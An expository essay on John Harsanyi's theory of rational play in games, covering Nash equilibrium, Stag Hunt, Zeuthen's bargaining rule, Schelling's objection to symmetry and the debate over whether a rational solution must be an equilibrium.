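# Harsanyi's theory of rational behaviour in games and the justification of equilibrium

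## Why does equilibrium need a justification?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose, as when firms set prices or drivers meet on a narrow road. Its most widely used concept is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced around 1950. It is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. John Harsanyi (1920–2000) was a Hungarian-born economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Reinhard Selten. He held that game theory should tell rational people what to do and what to expect of one another, and that wherever they cannot make binding agreements, the answer is a Nash equilibrium. From the 1960s to the 1990s he worked on a theory that would give such an answer for every game. Critics from decision theory, philosophy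 and game theory itself have replied that rationality alone is not enough to lead players to such an answer.

The difficulty arises when a decision involves a second person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10% chance of death by falling rock, and the third carries a 20% chance of a cobra bite. The traveller can watch the rocks and snakes for a while, estimate the odds and choose. But if the traveller is a fugitive, and a pursuer with a gun on the far bank must pick one bridge to guard, estimating those odds is no longer enough. The safe bridge looks best, which gives the pursuer a reason to wait there, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. She can follow that reasoning too, so perhaps he should risk the cobras, but she can also anticipate that, which leads back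 to the safe bridge. Her choice depends on what she expects him to do, and that depends on what she thinks he expects of her.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A payoff is a number measuring how much a player values an outcome, including anything the player cares about, such as winning or avoiding guilt. The numbers are assigned so that a rational player maximises expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. Their sizes therefore matter. For example, a rational player is indifferent between 2 for certain and an even chance of 4 or 0. But payoffs can't be compared between players because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's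 *Game Theory* points out, they have no common scale.

Players usually have to choose without knowing what the others will do. Game theorists call the probability distribution that a player assigns to the others' choices her conjecture. A best reply is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given that conjecture, so which strategies are best replies depends on what the player believes about the others.

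A strictly dominated strategy is not a best reply to any belief, because some other strategy does better whatever the other players do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whether the other cooperates (3 rather than 2) or defects (1 rather than 0), so cooperation is strictly dominated, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

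A dominating strategy can be mixed, meaning that it is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Suppose one action yields a payoff of 3 if the opponent goes left and 0 if she goes right, a second yields the reverse, and a third always yields 1. Neither of the first two actions dominates the third, but choosing between them with a fair coin does, because the expected payoff is 1.5 whatever the opponent does.

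A Nash equilibrium is then a combination of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. In symbols close to those of van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, write uᵢ(s) for player i's expected payoff when the players use the strategies s, and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. The combination s is an equilibrium if

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that mixed strategies count. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a handy test: if all the players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider.

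### Two games

In Stag Hunt, two hunters, A and B, have lost sight of each other, and each must decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. It takes both of them to bring down a stag. Either can catch a hare alone, but does better if the other isn't hunting hares too. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B: Stag | B: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
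| **A: Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched would drop from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched would drop from 2 to 0. The third equilibrium is in mixed strategies. If B hunts stag with probability p, A expects 4p from Stag and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from Hare. These are equal when p = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so if each plays Stag with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing. Each player then expects only 8/3, compared with 4 when both hunt stag, and with probability 4/9 one of them hunts stag alone and gets 0.

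The second game comes from *Rational Choice* (Sugden 1991), a survey of work on rationality by economists and philosophers. It is a lopsided version of Matching Pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin. A wants the sides to match and B wants them to differ.

| | B: Heads | B: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **A: Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. From heads-heads, B would switch to tails, then A would switch to tails, then B would switch back to heads, and then A would too. Any equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and a player will mix only if both actions have the same expected payoff. If B plays heads with probability q, A expects 2q from heads and 1 − q from tails, which are equal when q = 1/3. If A plays heads with probability p, B expects 1 − p from heads and 2p from tails, which are equal when p = 1/3. So in the only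 equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3. It is a little odd that each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs rather than their own.

### What rationality leaves open

Equilibrium hardly needs a justification in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has reason to defect whatever she believes the other will do, so her choice doesn't depend on that belief being correct.

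Other games require slightly stronger assumptions. In a version of Stag Hunt where A can take a stag alone, and gets 3 instead of 0 when he does, Stag strictly dominates Hare for him. B still has no dominated strategy, but if she knows his payoffs and knows that he is rational, she will expect him to hunt stag and do the same. In larger games, B may also need to know that A knows she is rational. Game theorists commonly make the much stronger assumption of common knowledge of rationality, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. Sugden's version also makes the description of the game common knowledge, along with every theorem that anyone could prove about it.

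Even if we grant this, the original Stag Hunt remains unresolved. Suppose A expects B to hunt hare, so he hunts hare. His expectation is reasonable, because B would hunt hare if she expected him to do so. Meanwhile, B expects him to hunt stag, on equally good grounds, so she hunts stag. Each has chosen a best reply to what they expect, and neither has assumed that the other is irrational. A gets 3 and B gets 0. The outcome is not an equilibrium because each held a false belief about the other, which the definition of a rational player does not rule out.

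Matching Pennies has the same gap even though it has only one equilibrium. Sugden traces the beliefs that could support heads for A. Heads is a best reply for A if he thinks B will play heads with probability at least 1/3. B would play heads if she thought A would play tails with probability at least 2/3. A would play tails if he thought B would play tails with probability at least 2/3, and B would play tails if she thought A would play heads with probability at least 1/3, which leads back to heads for A. No step in this loop is irrational, however long a player follows it, and a similar loop supports every action of either player. In equilibrium, however, each player must believe the other will play heads with probability exactly 1/3. A player who puts that probability at 0.3 or 0.35 has a single best reply and no reason to randomise.

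Equilibrium requires that players choose best replies to their conjectures and that those conjectures be right. Individual rationality covers only the first requirement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the second requires some process that leads the players to expect the same equilibrium. A conversation beforehand or a local custom about hunting might do this. But these depend on the particular players and their history, while Harsanyi's claim was about any rational players, including strangers who meet once.

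The problem mostly doesn't arise in two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) founded the field, argued convincingly that each player in such a game should use a maximin strategy, the one whose worst-case expected payoff is highest. In the following example, Column pays Row the amounts shown.

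| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Row 2** | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| **Row 3** | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Row can guarantee a payoff of at least 5 by playing Row 2, and Column can hold Row's payoff to at most 5 by playing Column 2. Neither player has to assume anything about how the other reasons to do this, and neither can expect to do better against a competent opponent.

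Outside zero-sum games, the same caution serves players badly. In Stag Hunt, the maximin strategy is Hare, which guarantees 2, so two cautious players miss the 4 each would get if both hunted the stag. In the lopsided Matching Pennies, B's maximin strategy is to play heads with probability 2/3, which gives her an expected 2/3 whatever A does. If A expects this, A will play heads every time, and if B expects that, she should play tails and collect 2. Yet B's maximin strategy guarantees her the same expected payoff as the equilibrium, while her equilibrium strategy would give her only 1/3 if A played tails, so she could reasonably ask why she should play it.

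Harsanyi's starting point was how little von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory settled. In *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games* (1962), he noted that it gives each player a unique payoff only in two-person zero-sum games and some other special cases. At the 1994 Nobel seminar, recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), he said that two-person zero-sum games have very few real applications outside the military field.

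### Advice, prediction and description

How much the gap matters depends on what the equilibrium is used for. Nash's thesis ends with two interpretations of equilibrium that, according to Kuhn and colleagues, appear in none of his other publications. In the first, he looked for a "rational" prediction of how rational people would play. In the second, which he called "mass action", players need not be rational or even know the structure of the game. Later writers have generally distinguished three uses of equilibrium.

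An adviser may use equilibrium to recommend a strategy to every player. Holt and Roth point out that with any other recommendation, at least one player would do better by ignoring the advice if everyone else followed it. Much of the disagreement between Harsanyi and his critics was about whether this is enough to prove that rational play must be an equilibrium.

A social scientist may use equilibrium to predict what people will do, assuming they are close enough to perfectly rational to work out the advice for themselves. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. The pair did not always defect, which counts directly against equilibrium as a prediction. An adviser can dismiss the result, either because the players chose badly or because a hundred rounds against the same person make a different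 game from one round.

The third use is to describe behaviour that has settled down. In Nash's mass-action story, large populations play the same game repeatedly against random opponents and notice which actions do well. A mixed strategy can then describe a population without anyone randomising. If a third of the people in B's position habitually show heads, A faces heads with probability 1/3. Biologists apply the same idea to animals, with natural selection in place of experience. The puzzle about conjectures is much less serious in this setting, because people who keep playing against the same population will learn what it does. But it is still uncertain whether behaviour will settle at all. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* cites the side-blotched lizard, whose three types of male each have the advantage over one of the others, so their numbers cycle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues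 (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that failure to converge on equilibrium is a general problem for adjustment processes that meet a minimal set of conditions.

People easily slide from one use of equilibrium to another. *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, a 1983 paper, argues that this habit has held back both useful prescriptions and useful predictions. Success in one use is also weak support for another. For example, a population of hunters would drift towards Hare over many seasons, but it doesn't follow that one hunter should choose Hare in a single hunt with a stranger.

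Harsanyi's case concerns advice first. In a passage that van Damme quotes, Harsanyi and Selten wrote in 1988 that the basic task of game theory is to "tell us what strategies rational players will follow", together with the expectations they can rationally hold about one another. This is a forecast about rational players, and it applies to actual people only so far as they resemble them. The part about expectations is the more ambitious one. Someone advising only A in Stag Hunt could tell A to hunt stag if A thinks the chance that B will do so is above 2/3. That advice is sound and needs no equilibrium, but it leaves A to come up with the probability. Harsanyi thought a theory of rationality should supply the probability as well, and *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* (Harsanyi 1966) added postulates about rational expectations to the usual ones about rational choice.

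## What did Harsanyi think a theory of rational play must do?

In his book *Rational Behaviour and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations*, Harsanyi (1977) treated game theory as one of three branches of a larger theory of rational behaviour. Individual decision theory is about a person rationally pursuing their own interests, ethics is about rationally pursuing the common interests of society, and game theory is about two or more people who interact while each rationally pursues their own interests.

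The first two branches, decision theory and ethics, both come down to one person making a choice. In ethics, according to *Harsanyi, John Charles*, an encyclopedia entry on his life and work, he imagined an impartial observer who compares societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in them, with that person's tastes and circumstances. The observer is then choosing between gambles, and one who maximises expected payoff will prefer the society whose members are best off on average. Harsanyi wanted to reach equally strong results in game theory, starting from the same principle.

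He also wanted every game to have a determinate solution, meaning that the theory picks exactly one outcome. In *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games*, he claimed that a few extra postulates about rationality were enough for this in "all known classes of games". By 1966, he claimed it for all classes of games.

In some games, a simple rule is enough to choose between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. In Stag Hunt, each hunter gets 4 when both hunt stag and 2 when both hunt hare. If rational players always expect each other to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, they will hunt stag. But suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, and one prefers a concert and the other a film. Both going to the concert and both going to the film are equilibria, and neither is better for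 both friends. Harsanyi thought that the solution to games like this depends on how the players would bargain, and he applied this idea even to players who have no chance to talk. He and Selten later developed a more general way of choosing between equilibria.

Telling a hunter only that stag and hare are both reasonable choices does not help the hunter much in deciding between them. This is a reason to demand a single answer for every game, even though that demand may seem excessive.

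### The circle and the postulates

Harsanyi saw the same obstacle that the fugitive faced at the river. In *Bargaining and Conflict Situations in the Light of a New Approach to Game Theory* (1965), he wrote that choosing a strategy would be an ordinary maximisation problem if we could take a player's expectations about the others as given. He argued that game theory can't do this, because one of its most important tasks is to work out what intelligent players can rationally expect of each other. He put the problem more bluntly in *Rationality postulates for game situations* (1977), a chapter of the later book. You choose your strategy according to what you expect of your rational opponents, and they choose theirs according to what they expect of you, so there is, or at least appears to be, a "vicious circle".

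Maximising expected payoff won't break the circle, since it only turns expectations into choices, and the expectations are what is missing. Harsanyi thought that the only way out was to add criteria for the expectations themselves. He therefore used two classes of postulates, which he wrote as instructions to a player. The first class covers rational behaviour in the narrow sense:

- Maximin: if a game is unprofitable to you, meaning that you can't hope for more than your maximin payoff, use a maximin strategy.
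- Best reply: if a game is profitable to you, use a best reply to the other players' strategies, as far as your binding agreements allow.
- Subjective best reply: when you bargain, do whatever has the highest expected payoff, given the probabilities you assign to the others' behaviour.
- Acceptance of higher payoffs: if you would accept a certain payoff in bargaining, be willing to accept a higher one.

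The second class covers rational expectations:

- Mutually expected rationality: expect other rational players to follow these same postulates, and act on that expectation.
- Symmetric expectations: don't expect a rational opponent to concede more than you would concede in the same position.
- Expected independence of irrelevant variables: don't expect a rational opponent's bargaining to depend on anything that these postulates give no reason to treat as relevant.

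A decision theorist would object to little in the first class of postulates apart from maximin. The second class is much more ambitious. Mutually expected rationality requires each player to expect the others to follow all seven postulates, including the ones about expectations, and not just to maximise expected payoff.

In 1966 Harsanyi concluded from the two classes that only two things influence how rational players bargain: the payoffs each player would get from the possible outcomes, and the probabilities each assigns to the others' accepting or rejecting those outcomes. He added that only the payoffs are independent variables, because they determine the probabilities. So if you know what every outcome is worth to both bargainers, and that both are rational, you can work out what each believes about the other without knowing their reputations or what happened last time. Spohn (1982),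 in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, thought this was basically wrong and could find no argument for it in the 1966 paper. Harsanyi's work on bargaining at least shows how it might be true.

### Zeuthen's rule

Frederik Zeuthen, a Danish economist, proposed a theory of bargaining in 1930, well before game theory was a subject. In it, two players each make a proposal. If neither gives way, both get nothing, so each must decide whether holding out is worth the risk.

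Let a be the payoff that A would get from his own proposal, and a′ the payoff he would get from B's. If A accepts B's proposal, he gets a′ for certain. If he holds out, and the probability that B will hold out too is p, he expects (1 − p)a. Holding out is at least as good as accepting when

p ≤ (a − a′)/a.

The right-hand side is A's risk limit, the highest probability of a breakdown that he can rationally accept. If b is B's payoff from her own proposal and b′ is her payoff from his, her risk limit is (b − b′)/b. Zeuthen's rule is that the player with the lower risk limit makes the next concession, which need not mean accepting the other's proposal in full.

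Suppose A and B have 100 to divide. A's payoff is the amount of money he gets, while B's is the square root of the amount she gets, and both get 0 if there is no deal. A asks for 80, which would leave B with 20. B proposes an equal split. A's risk limit is (80 − 50)/80 = 0.375. B would get √50 ≈ 7.07 from her proposal and √20 ≈ 4.47 from his, so her limit is about 0.368. B has to concede because her limit is slightly lower.

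The table shows the next few steps, assuming that they deal in whole units and that each concedes only enough to make the other's limit the lower of the two.

| A asks for | B offers A | A's risk limit | B's risk limit | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 0.375 | 0.368 | B |
| 80 | 52 | 0.350 | 0.355 | A |
| 79 | 52 | 0.342 | 0.339 | B |
| 79 | 53 | 0.329 | 0.332 | A |

A little algebra shows where the concessions end. A's limit is lower than B's exactly when a′b, the product of the two players' payoffs under B's proposal, is greater than ab′, the product under A's proposal. So the player whose proposal has the lower product always concedes. At the start, A's proposal has a product of about 358 and B's has a product of about 354. Each concession replaces the lower product with a higher one, and the players can stop only when they reach the division with the highest product.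 Here that division gives A two-thirds of the money, or about 66.67, and B about 33.33.

Nash had already reached the same answer in 1950. He listed conditions that a reasonable solution to a two-person bargaining problem should meet, and proved that only the outcome with the highest product of the players' payoffs, each measured from what that player gets if there is no deal, meets them all. He did not describe how the players would bargain. In 1956 Harsanyi showed that Zeuthen's process leads to Nash's solution, and argued that players who maximise expected payoff would follow Zeuthen's rule.

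B gets less because she has more to fear from a breakdown. Her first 20 units of money are worth 4.47 to her and the next 30 add only 2.60, so she has relatively little to gain by risking the 20 to get the 30. Multiplying all her payoffs by 1,000 would leave both risk limits the same, so this doesn't involve comparing her payoffs with A's.

### How the postulates support the rule

The calculation of the risk limits uses only the subjective best reply postulate, under which B should concede only if she thinks there is more than a 36.8% chance that A will hold out. Perhaps she has dealt with A before, thinks he is bluffing and puts the chance at 20%. Her expected payoff from holding out is then 0.8 × 7.07 ≈ 5.66, which is more than the 4.47 she would get by accepting his proposal.

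Harsanyi's postulates about expectations rule out this belief. B can't expect A's decision to depend on his personality or on their history, because those are irrelevant variables, so only the two risk limits can matter. Suppose she holds out and expects A to give way. In A's position she would have the higher risk limit, which could only make her more willing to hold out than she already is. She is therefore expecting A to make a concession that she would not make in his place, which violates the symmetric expectations postulate. So if one of them is going to give way, it must be B. A can work this out too and will hold out, so B should put the probability of that at 1 instead of 0.2, and concede.

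In this sense, payoffs fix probabilities. The players start out believing only that both are rational, and the theory derives their other beliefs about each other from the payoffs. The result is impressive, but nearly all of it comes from the second class of postulates. A critic can accept that B should maximise her expected payoff and still ask why she would be wrong to think that A is bluffing.

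### Schelling's objection

The economist Thomas Schelling thought the symmetry assumption was the weak point. He attacked it in a paper for the RAND Corporation, *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1958), and again in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Harsanyi had defended symmetry in 1956 with the example of two firms that have the same costs, the same size and even managers with the same personalities. Everyone would expect them to agree on equal profits, since neither would grant the other better terms than it could get in return. Schelling (1980) asks what mistake two people would be making if they agreed on an unequal split. They have $100 to divide, their payoffs are proportional to the money, and they readily agree that A will get $80 and B will get $20. B explains that she expected A to demand $80, that she knew he expected her to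 accept, and so on. A gives a matching account, and all their expectations were correct. If B had insisted on $50, they would have failed to agree, and it is hard to see how that would have been more rational.

Players could arrive at such an odd expectation together by following a clue. To the nearest penny, there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 so that each player gets something. Schelling thinks the players need a clue to pick out one of them, but any clue will do if both notice it and expect the other to follow it. A sign on the blackboard might read "A-$80, B-$20", or they might have seen a bulletin reporting that the last two players split the money that way. An equal split is a clue of the same kind. It may often be the best one available, particularly if the players know nothing about each other and have only the numbers to go on. But how often players follow it rather than other clues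 is an empirical question, which a theorist can't answer by reflecting on the meaning of "rational".

Harsanyi needs both the postulate of symmetric expectations and the postulate about irrelevant variables to rule out the $80 agreement. Under symmetric expectations alone, A can defend expecting B to settle for $20 by saying that he would have done the same if the sign had been the other way round. This defence works only if B's position includes the sign, and the postulate about irrelevant variables removes the sign from the description of the situation. Schelling had noticed that the original argument combined two assumptions in this way. One is that I won't concede more than I would expect from you if we changed places. The other is that symmetry is the only thing I can use to work out what that would be.

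Harsanyi replied in *On the Rationality Postulates Underlying the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1961). He defended symmetry as a condition on what rational players can expect of each other, which need not follow from the pursuit of their own payoffs alone. His later lists separate postulates about expectations from postulates about pursuing one's own payoffs. The distinction answers the complaint that he had hidden symmetry inside the definition of rational choice, but it does much less to explain why a player who has seen the sign, and knows that the other player has too, should ignore it.

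That matters most when symmetry does not help the players choose. In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa considered a game with two equilibria, each better for a different player. They rejected both, because for any reason one player can give for preferring one equilibrium, the other player can give a matching reason for preferring the other. They concluded that both players seemed bound to lose. Schelling thought this was too pessimistic, because both players would do better by following an arbitrary clue. The player it disfavoured should accept the smaller gain, since the alternative is worse for both.

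Schelling's second complaint was about the bargaining process itself. If the players must agree by midnight and have identical opportunities to make and change offers, there must be a last moment at which they can do so, and each will then make a final offer without seeing the other's. A player who dislikes how the talks are going can wait for that moment. The negotiation therefore reduces to one simultaneous choice, and the players "do not need to show up until 11:59". If this is right, the outcome depends on what the players expect at the end, not on a sequence of concessions like the one in the table.

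He argued that real bargainers try to break the symmetry. Imagine the room has a turnstile that lets people out but not back in, and a player's last offer stands after they leave. If one player can write down a demand for $80, make sure the other has seen it and walk out, they have probably won, because the player left behind can only take $20 or nothing. Harsanyi could include the turnstile in a new description of the game and analyse that instead. But the analyst then has to know about the turnstile, and who is standing closer to it, before working out what a rational player would do.

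Harsanyi and Schelling were partly answering different questions. Harsanyi wanted to know what rational strangers would do if guided only by the payoffs. Schelling admitted that symmetry, even the rather sophisticated kind in Nash's theory, may be all such players have to coordinate on, but he denied that they are the normal case. The blackboard example succeeds as a criticism of the claim that payoffs determine expectations for rational players in general.

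The two players in that example maximise their payoffs, know each other's payoffs and predict each other perfectly, but the payoffs alone don't explain what they expect. Game theorists mostly followed Harsanyi anyway. Innocenti (2008), in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, compares the two approaches and finds that later theorists fully developed only Harsanyi's.

### Unprofitable games

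The maximin postulate is surprising in a theory built on maximising expected payoff. Because of it, Harsanyi did not always recommend an equilibrium. The exceptions are games in which equilibrium offers a player no more than they could guarantee for themselves.

The lopsided version of Matching Pennies is one of these, since B's maximin strategy guarantees her the same 2/3 that she expects in equilibrium. Harsanyi advised her to play the maximin strategy, which is heads with probability 2/3. A's equilibrium strategy, unlike B's, is also his maximin strategy. He plays heads with probability 1/3 and expects 2/3 whatever B does.

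This is sensible advice for B if she has no idea what A will do, but it fits badly with the rest of the theory because A is supposed to expect her to follow it. If B plays heads with probability 2/3, A can get an expected 4/3 by always playing heads, which is twice what his maximin strategy gives him. The game was unprofitable to A only on the assumption that he couldn't hope for more than 2/3, and he can hope for more if he expects B to follow this advice. If he therefore plays heads, B should switch to tails, which brings back the circular reasoning that the postulates were meant to stop.

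Harsanyi's later theory has no such exception. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, which he and Selten published in 1988, selects an equilibrium in every noncooperative game. This game has only one, so under that theory B should play heads with probability 1/3. The change began before the 1977 book came out. According to *Harsanyi, John Charles*, Harsanyi offered a new rationale for mixed equilibria in 1973, and his 1975 tracing procedure, a method for moving from players' initial beliefs to a solution, always ends at an equilibrium.

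## Must a rational solution be an equilibrium?

Harsanyi's later theory always selects an equilibrium, and most game theorists would say that any theory of rational play has to. The usual reason is a short argument that doesn't depend on his account of bargaining:

1. There is a correct theory of how rational people play games.
2. For every game, it names one strategy for each player.
3. The players know the theory, and each expects the others to follow it.
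4. A player with that expectation must have no reason to depart from her own named strategy. Otherwise, rational players would not do what the theory of rational play says they do.
5. So each named strategy is a best reply to the others, and together they form a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that, according to the theory, A should hunt stag and B should hunt hare. A knows the theory, so he expects B to hunt hare. He would then get 2 by hunting hare and 0 by hunting stag, so the theory is wrong about A. The same test rules out every combination in Stag Hunt except the three equilibria.

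Step 4 applies only when players can't bind themselves. At the Nobel seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, Harsanyi credited Nash with separating cooperative games, in which players can fully commit to a strategy, from non-cooperative games, in which they can't. If A had signed an enforceable contract to hunt stag, it wouldn't matter that he would rather hunt hare.

### Where the argument came from

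Von Neumann and Morgenstern used an early version of this argument in section 17.3 of their 1944 book. They imagined a complete and convincing theory of two-person zero-sum games. A player who followed it would have to assume that the opponent, who also knew the theory, had found out her strategy. A satisfactory theory must therefore recommend strategies that do not leave a player worse off if the opponent finds them out. Van Damme calls this argument indirect because the theorist assumes that a good theory exists and then works out what properties it must have. In zero-sum games there is also a direct argument for maximin strategies, since they guarantee their payoff whatever the opponent believes.

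Nash extended the indirect argument to games in general. The "rational" prediction in his thesis rests on three principles: the prediction should be unique, the players should be able to use it, and knowledge of it should not lead them to act against it. Streb (2015) points out in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium* that Nash had already written in his 1950 bargaining paper that the unique solution gives the players their rational expectations.

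Streb thinks this settled an old dispute about the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described two producers of mineral water, each choosing the best output given the other's. Economists could see where the two outputs would balance, but they weren't convinced by Cournot's account of how the producers got there, because the producers seemed to ignore information they had. Nash's players know the game, so they can solve it and use the solution to predict each other.

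Luce and Raiffa stated the argument more carefully in 1957, in a passage that van Damme quotes in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991). If the theory is to name a strategy for each player, and knowing the theory must not lead anyone to choose differently, then "the strategies isolated by the theory must be equilibrium points". Both conditions are explicit there, but they are easy to overlook. In his later survey, van Damme gives the same argument, including the uniqueness condition, and then concludes that a satisfactory theory "necessarily must prescribe a Nash equilibrium in each game". He does add, a page later, that the argument seems to need a theory that selects one equilibrium in each game, and that this is a serious problem for games with several equilibria.

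### The missing premise

Steps 3 to 5 are sound. They show that if a game has a unique rational solution and the players know it, that solution is an equilibrium, but they don't show that the game has such a solution.

People solving sudoku puzzles sometimes use the same kind of reasoning. They reject any pattern of numbers that would leave two ways to complete the grid. This works because the setter has promised that the puzzle has only one solution, but we have no such guarantee that a game has only one rational solution.

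Even a game with only one equilibrium needs a promise. In this game, A chooses the row and B chooses the column.

| | B: Left | B: Centre | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: Middle** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A: Bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 3 | 4, 0 |

The only equilibrium, even counting mixed strategies, is Middle and Centre, which gives each player a payoff of 1. If a unique rational solution exists, this is it. But suppose A plays Top because he expects Left. He expects Left because he thinks B expects Bottom. B would expect Bottom if she thought A expected Right, and A would expect Right if he thought B expected Top. The reasoning has returned to Top, and each choice is a best reply to what that player expects. Similar reasoning can justify Bottom, Left or Right.

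A theory could therefore allow A to play any of his three rows and B any of her three columns, depending on what each expects the other to play. Knowing this theory would give neither player a reason to do something it forbids, so it isn't self-defeating. Step 2 excludes it only because it doesn't specify a single strategy for each player, and nothing so far has justified that step.

Sugden gives a reason to doubt that step. He calls a theory of choice determinate if it prescribes a single action once we know all of a person's desires and beliefs, except when the person is indifferent. He traces to David Hume the view that reason is an instrument for achieving whatever ends a person has, and argues that even determinacy in this sense doesn't follow from it. Step 2 demands much more, because it requires a single answer before we know what the players believe about each other.

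For some games, we can prove that a single answer exists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, or the version of Stag Hunt in which A can take a stag alone, the players can find it by discarding strictly dominated strategies, so nobody has to assume steps 1 and 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these games as an exception to its general verdict that equilibrium lacks a justification in one-off games. In the three-by-three game above, no strategy is strictly dominated, so the players cannot find an answer this way.

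Harsanyi responded by building the theory. If he could derive one solution for every game from acceptable postulates, as he claimed to have done in 1966, steps 1 and 2 would be results rather than assumptions. This is the right sort of response, but deriving a single solution for each game is not enough. A theory that always prescribes hunting stag in Stag Hunt and one that always prescribes hunting hare are both determinate, and both pass the test in step 4. Yet if A has learned the first and B the second, A will catch nothing. So Harsanyi also has to show that rational players could not have adopted a different theory.

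Another response is to give up deriving equilibrium from rationality. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, say that common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality gives rather weak results. They suggest supposing instead that there is an established way of playing the game, and asking what properties it must have if rational players are to follow it. In one version, game theorists advise every player, and all give the same advice. Hillas and Kohlberg would even allow the advice to depend on real-life features that the model leaves out.

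That makes the argument for equilibrium secure, but with a consequence Harsanyi would not have wanted to accept. If advice can depend on features outside the model, such as the sign on Schelling's blackboard, then payoffs no longer determine what rational players expect. The argument also does not cover two strangers with no established way of playing.

Hillas and Kohlberg trace another version to Harsanyi. If players know only the rules of the game, they all have the same information, so perhaps they should all make the same assessment of how people will play. But the argument works only if the information supports exactly one assessment. Two doctors, for example, can read the same ambiguous scan and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

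Equilibrium also has an axiomatic defence, due to Bezalel Peleg and Stef Tijs and described by van Damme. They start from the modest requirement that the solution of a one-player game consists of the actions that maximise the player's payoff. They also require consistency, meaning that if some players are committed to a solution, what it prescribes for the rest must be a solution to the smaller game that remains. If everyone except B is committed, the remaining game has one player, so B must choose a best reply to the others' strategies. The same is true of every player, so the solution must be an equilibrium.

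The proof depends on the others' commitment, which lets B treat their strategies as fixed, much as the traveller at the river could treat the falling rocks. In the real game, she doesn't know what they will do. Peleg and Tijs add a third axiom, which lets them infer solutions of the whole game from solutions of the smaller games, and so recover the full set of equilibria. Harsanyi wanted a single solution, but this set often contains more than one equilibrium.

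### The exchange of 1972

The philosopher Edward McClennen challenged the argument in *An incompleteness problem in Harsanyi's general theory of games* (1972). He criticised what he called the Reductio Argument and the Incentive Argument, and proposed a different concept of rationality.

Each of the two names fits one way of putting the argument for equilibrium. In a reductio, we suppose that the rational solution is not an equilibrium. Some player then has a better reply than the strategy the solution names for her, so it isn't rational for her to play that strategy, which contradicts the supposition that the solution is rational. An argument from incentives is more practical. If you tell people to play something other than an equilibrium, at least one of them will gain by ignoring you. Both arguments start from a given solution. The charge of incompleteness is natural if Harsanyi's postulates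 require a player to choose a best reply to people who follow the same postulates, but don't specify which strategies those people will choose.

Harsanyi (1972) replied in the same volume of the journal with *Notes on the so-called incompleteness problem*, arguing that McClennen had misunderstood what rationality postulates mean. He claimed that McClennen relied on an assumption about these postulates, which Harsanyi named the Implication Principle and considered invalid. Without it, he wrote, the criticisms of both arguments "fall to the ground".

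He then attacked McClennen's alternative concept of rationality, arguing that it doesn't match how intelligent egoists behave in real life, is incompatible with game theory's definition of payoffs, and would be highly dangerous as a practical guide. These objections suggest that McClennen's rational player would sometimes pass up a personal gain. That would fit McClennen's later work on resolute choice, in which he argued that a rational person can stick to a plan even when abandoning it would benefit them.

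The objection about payoffs is the strongest, because payoffs already include everything a player cares about. Suppose B says that she will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because she values fairness more than the extra gain from defecting. Then the payoffs in the table are wrong, and she isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the payoffs are right, it is difficult to see how choosing the smaller one could be rational.

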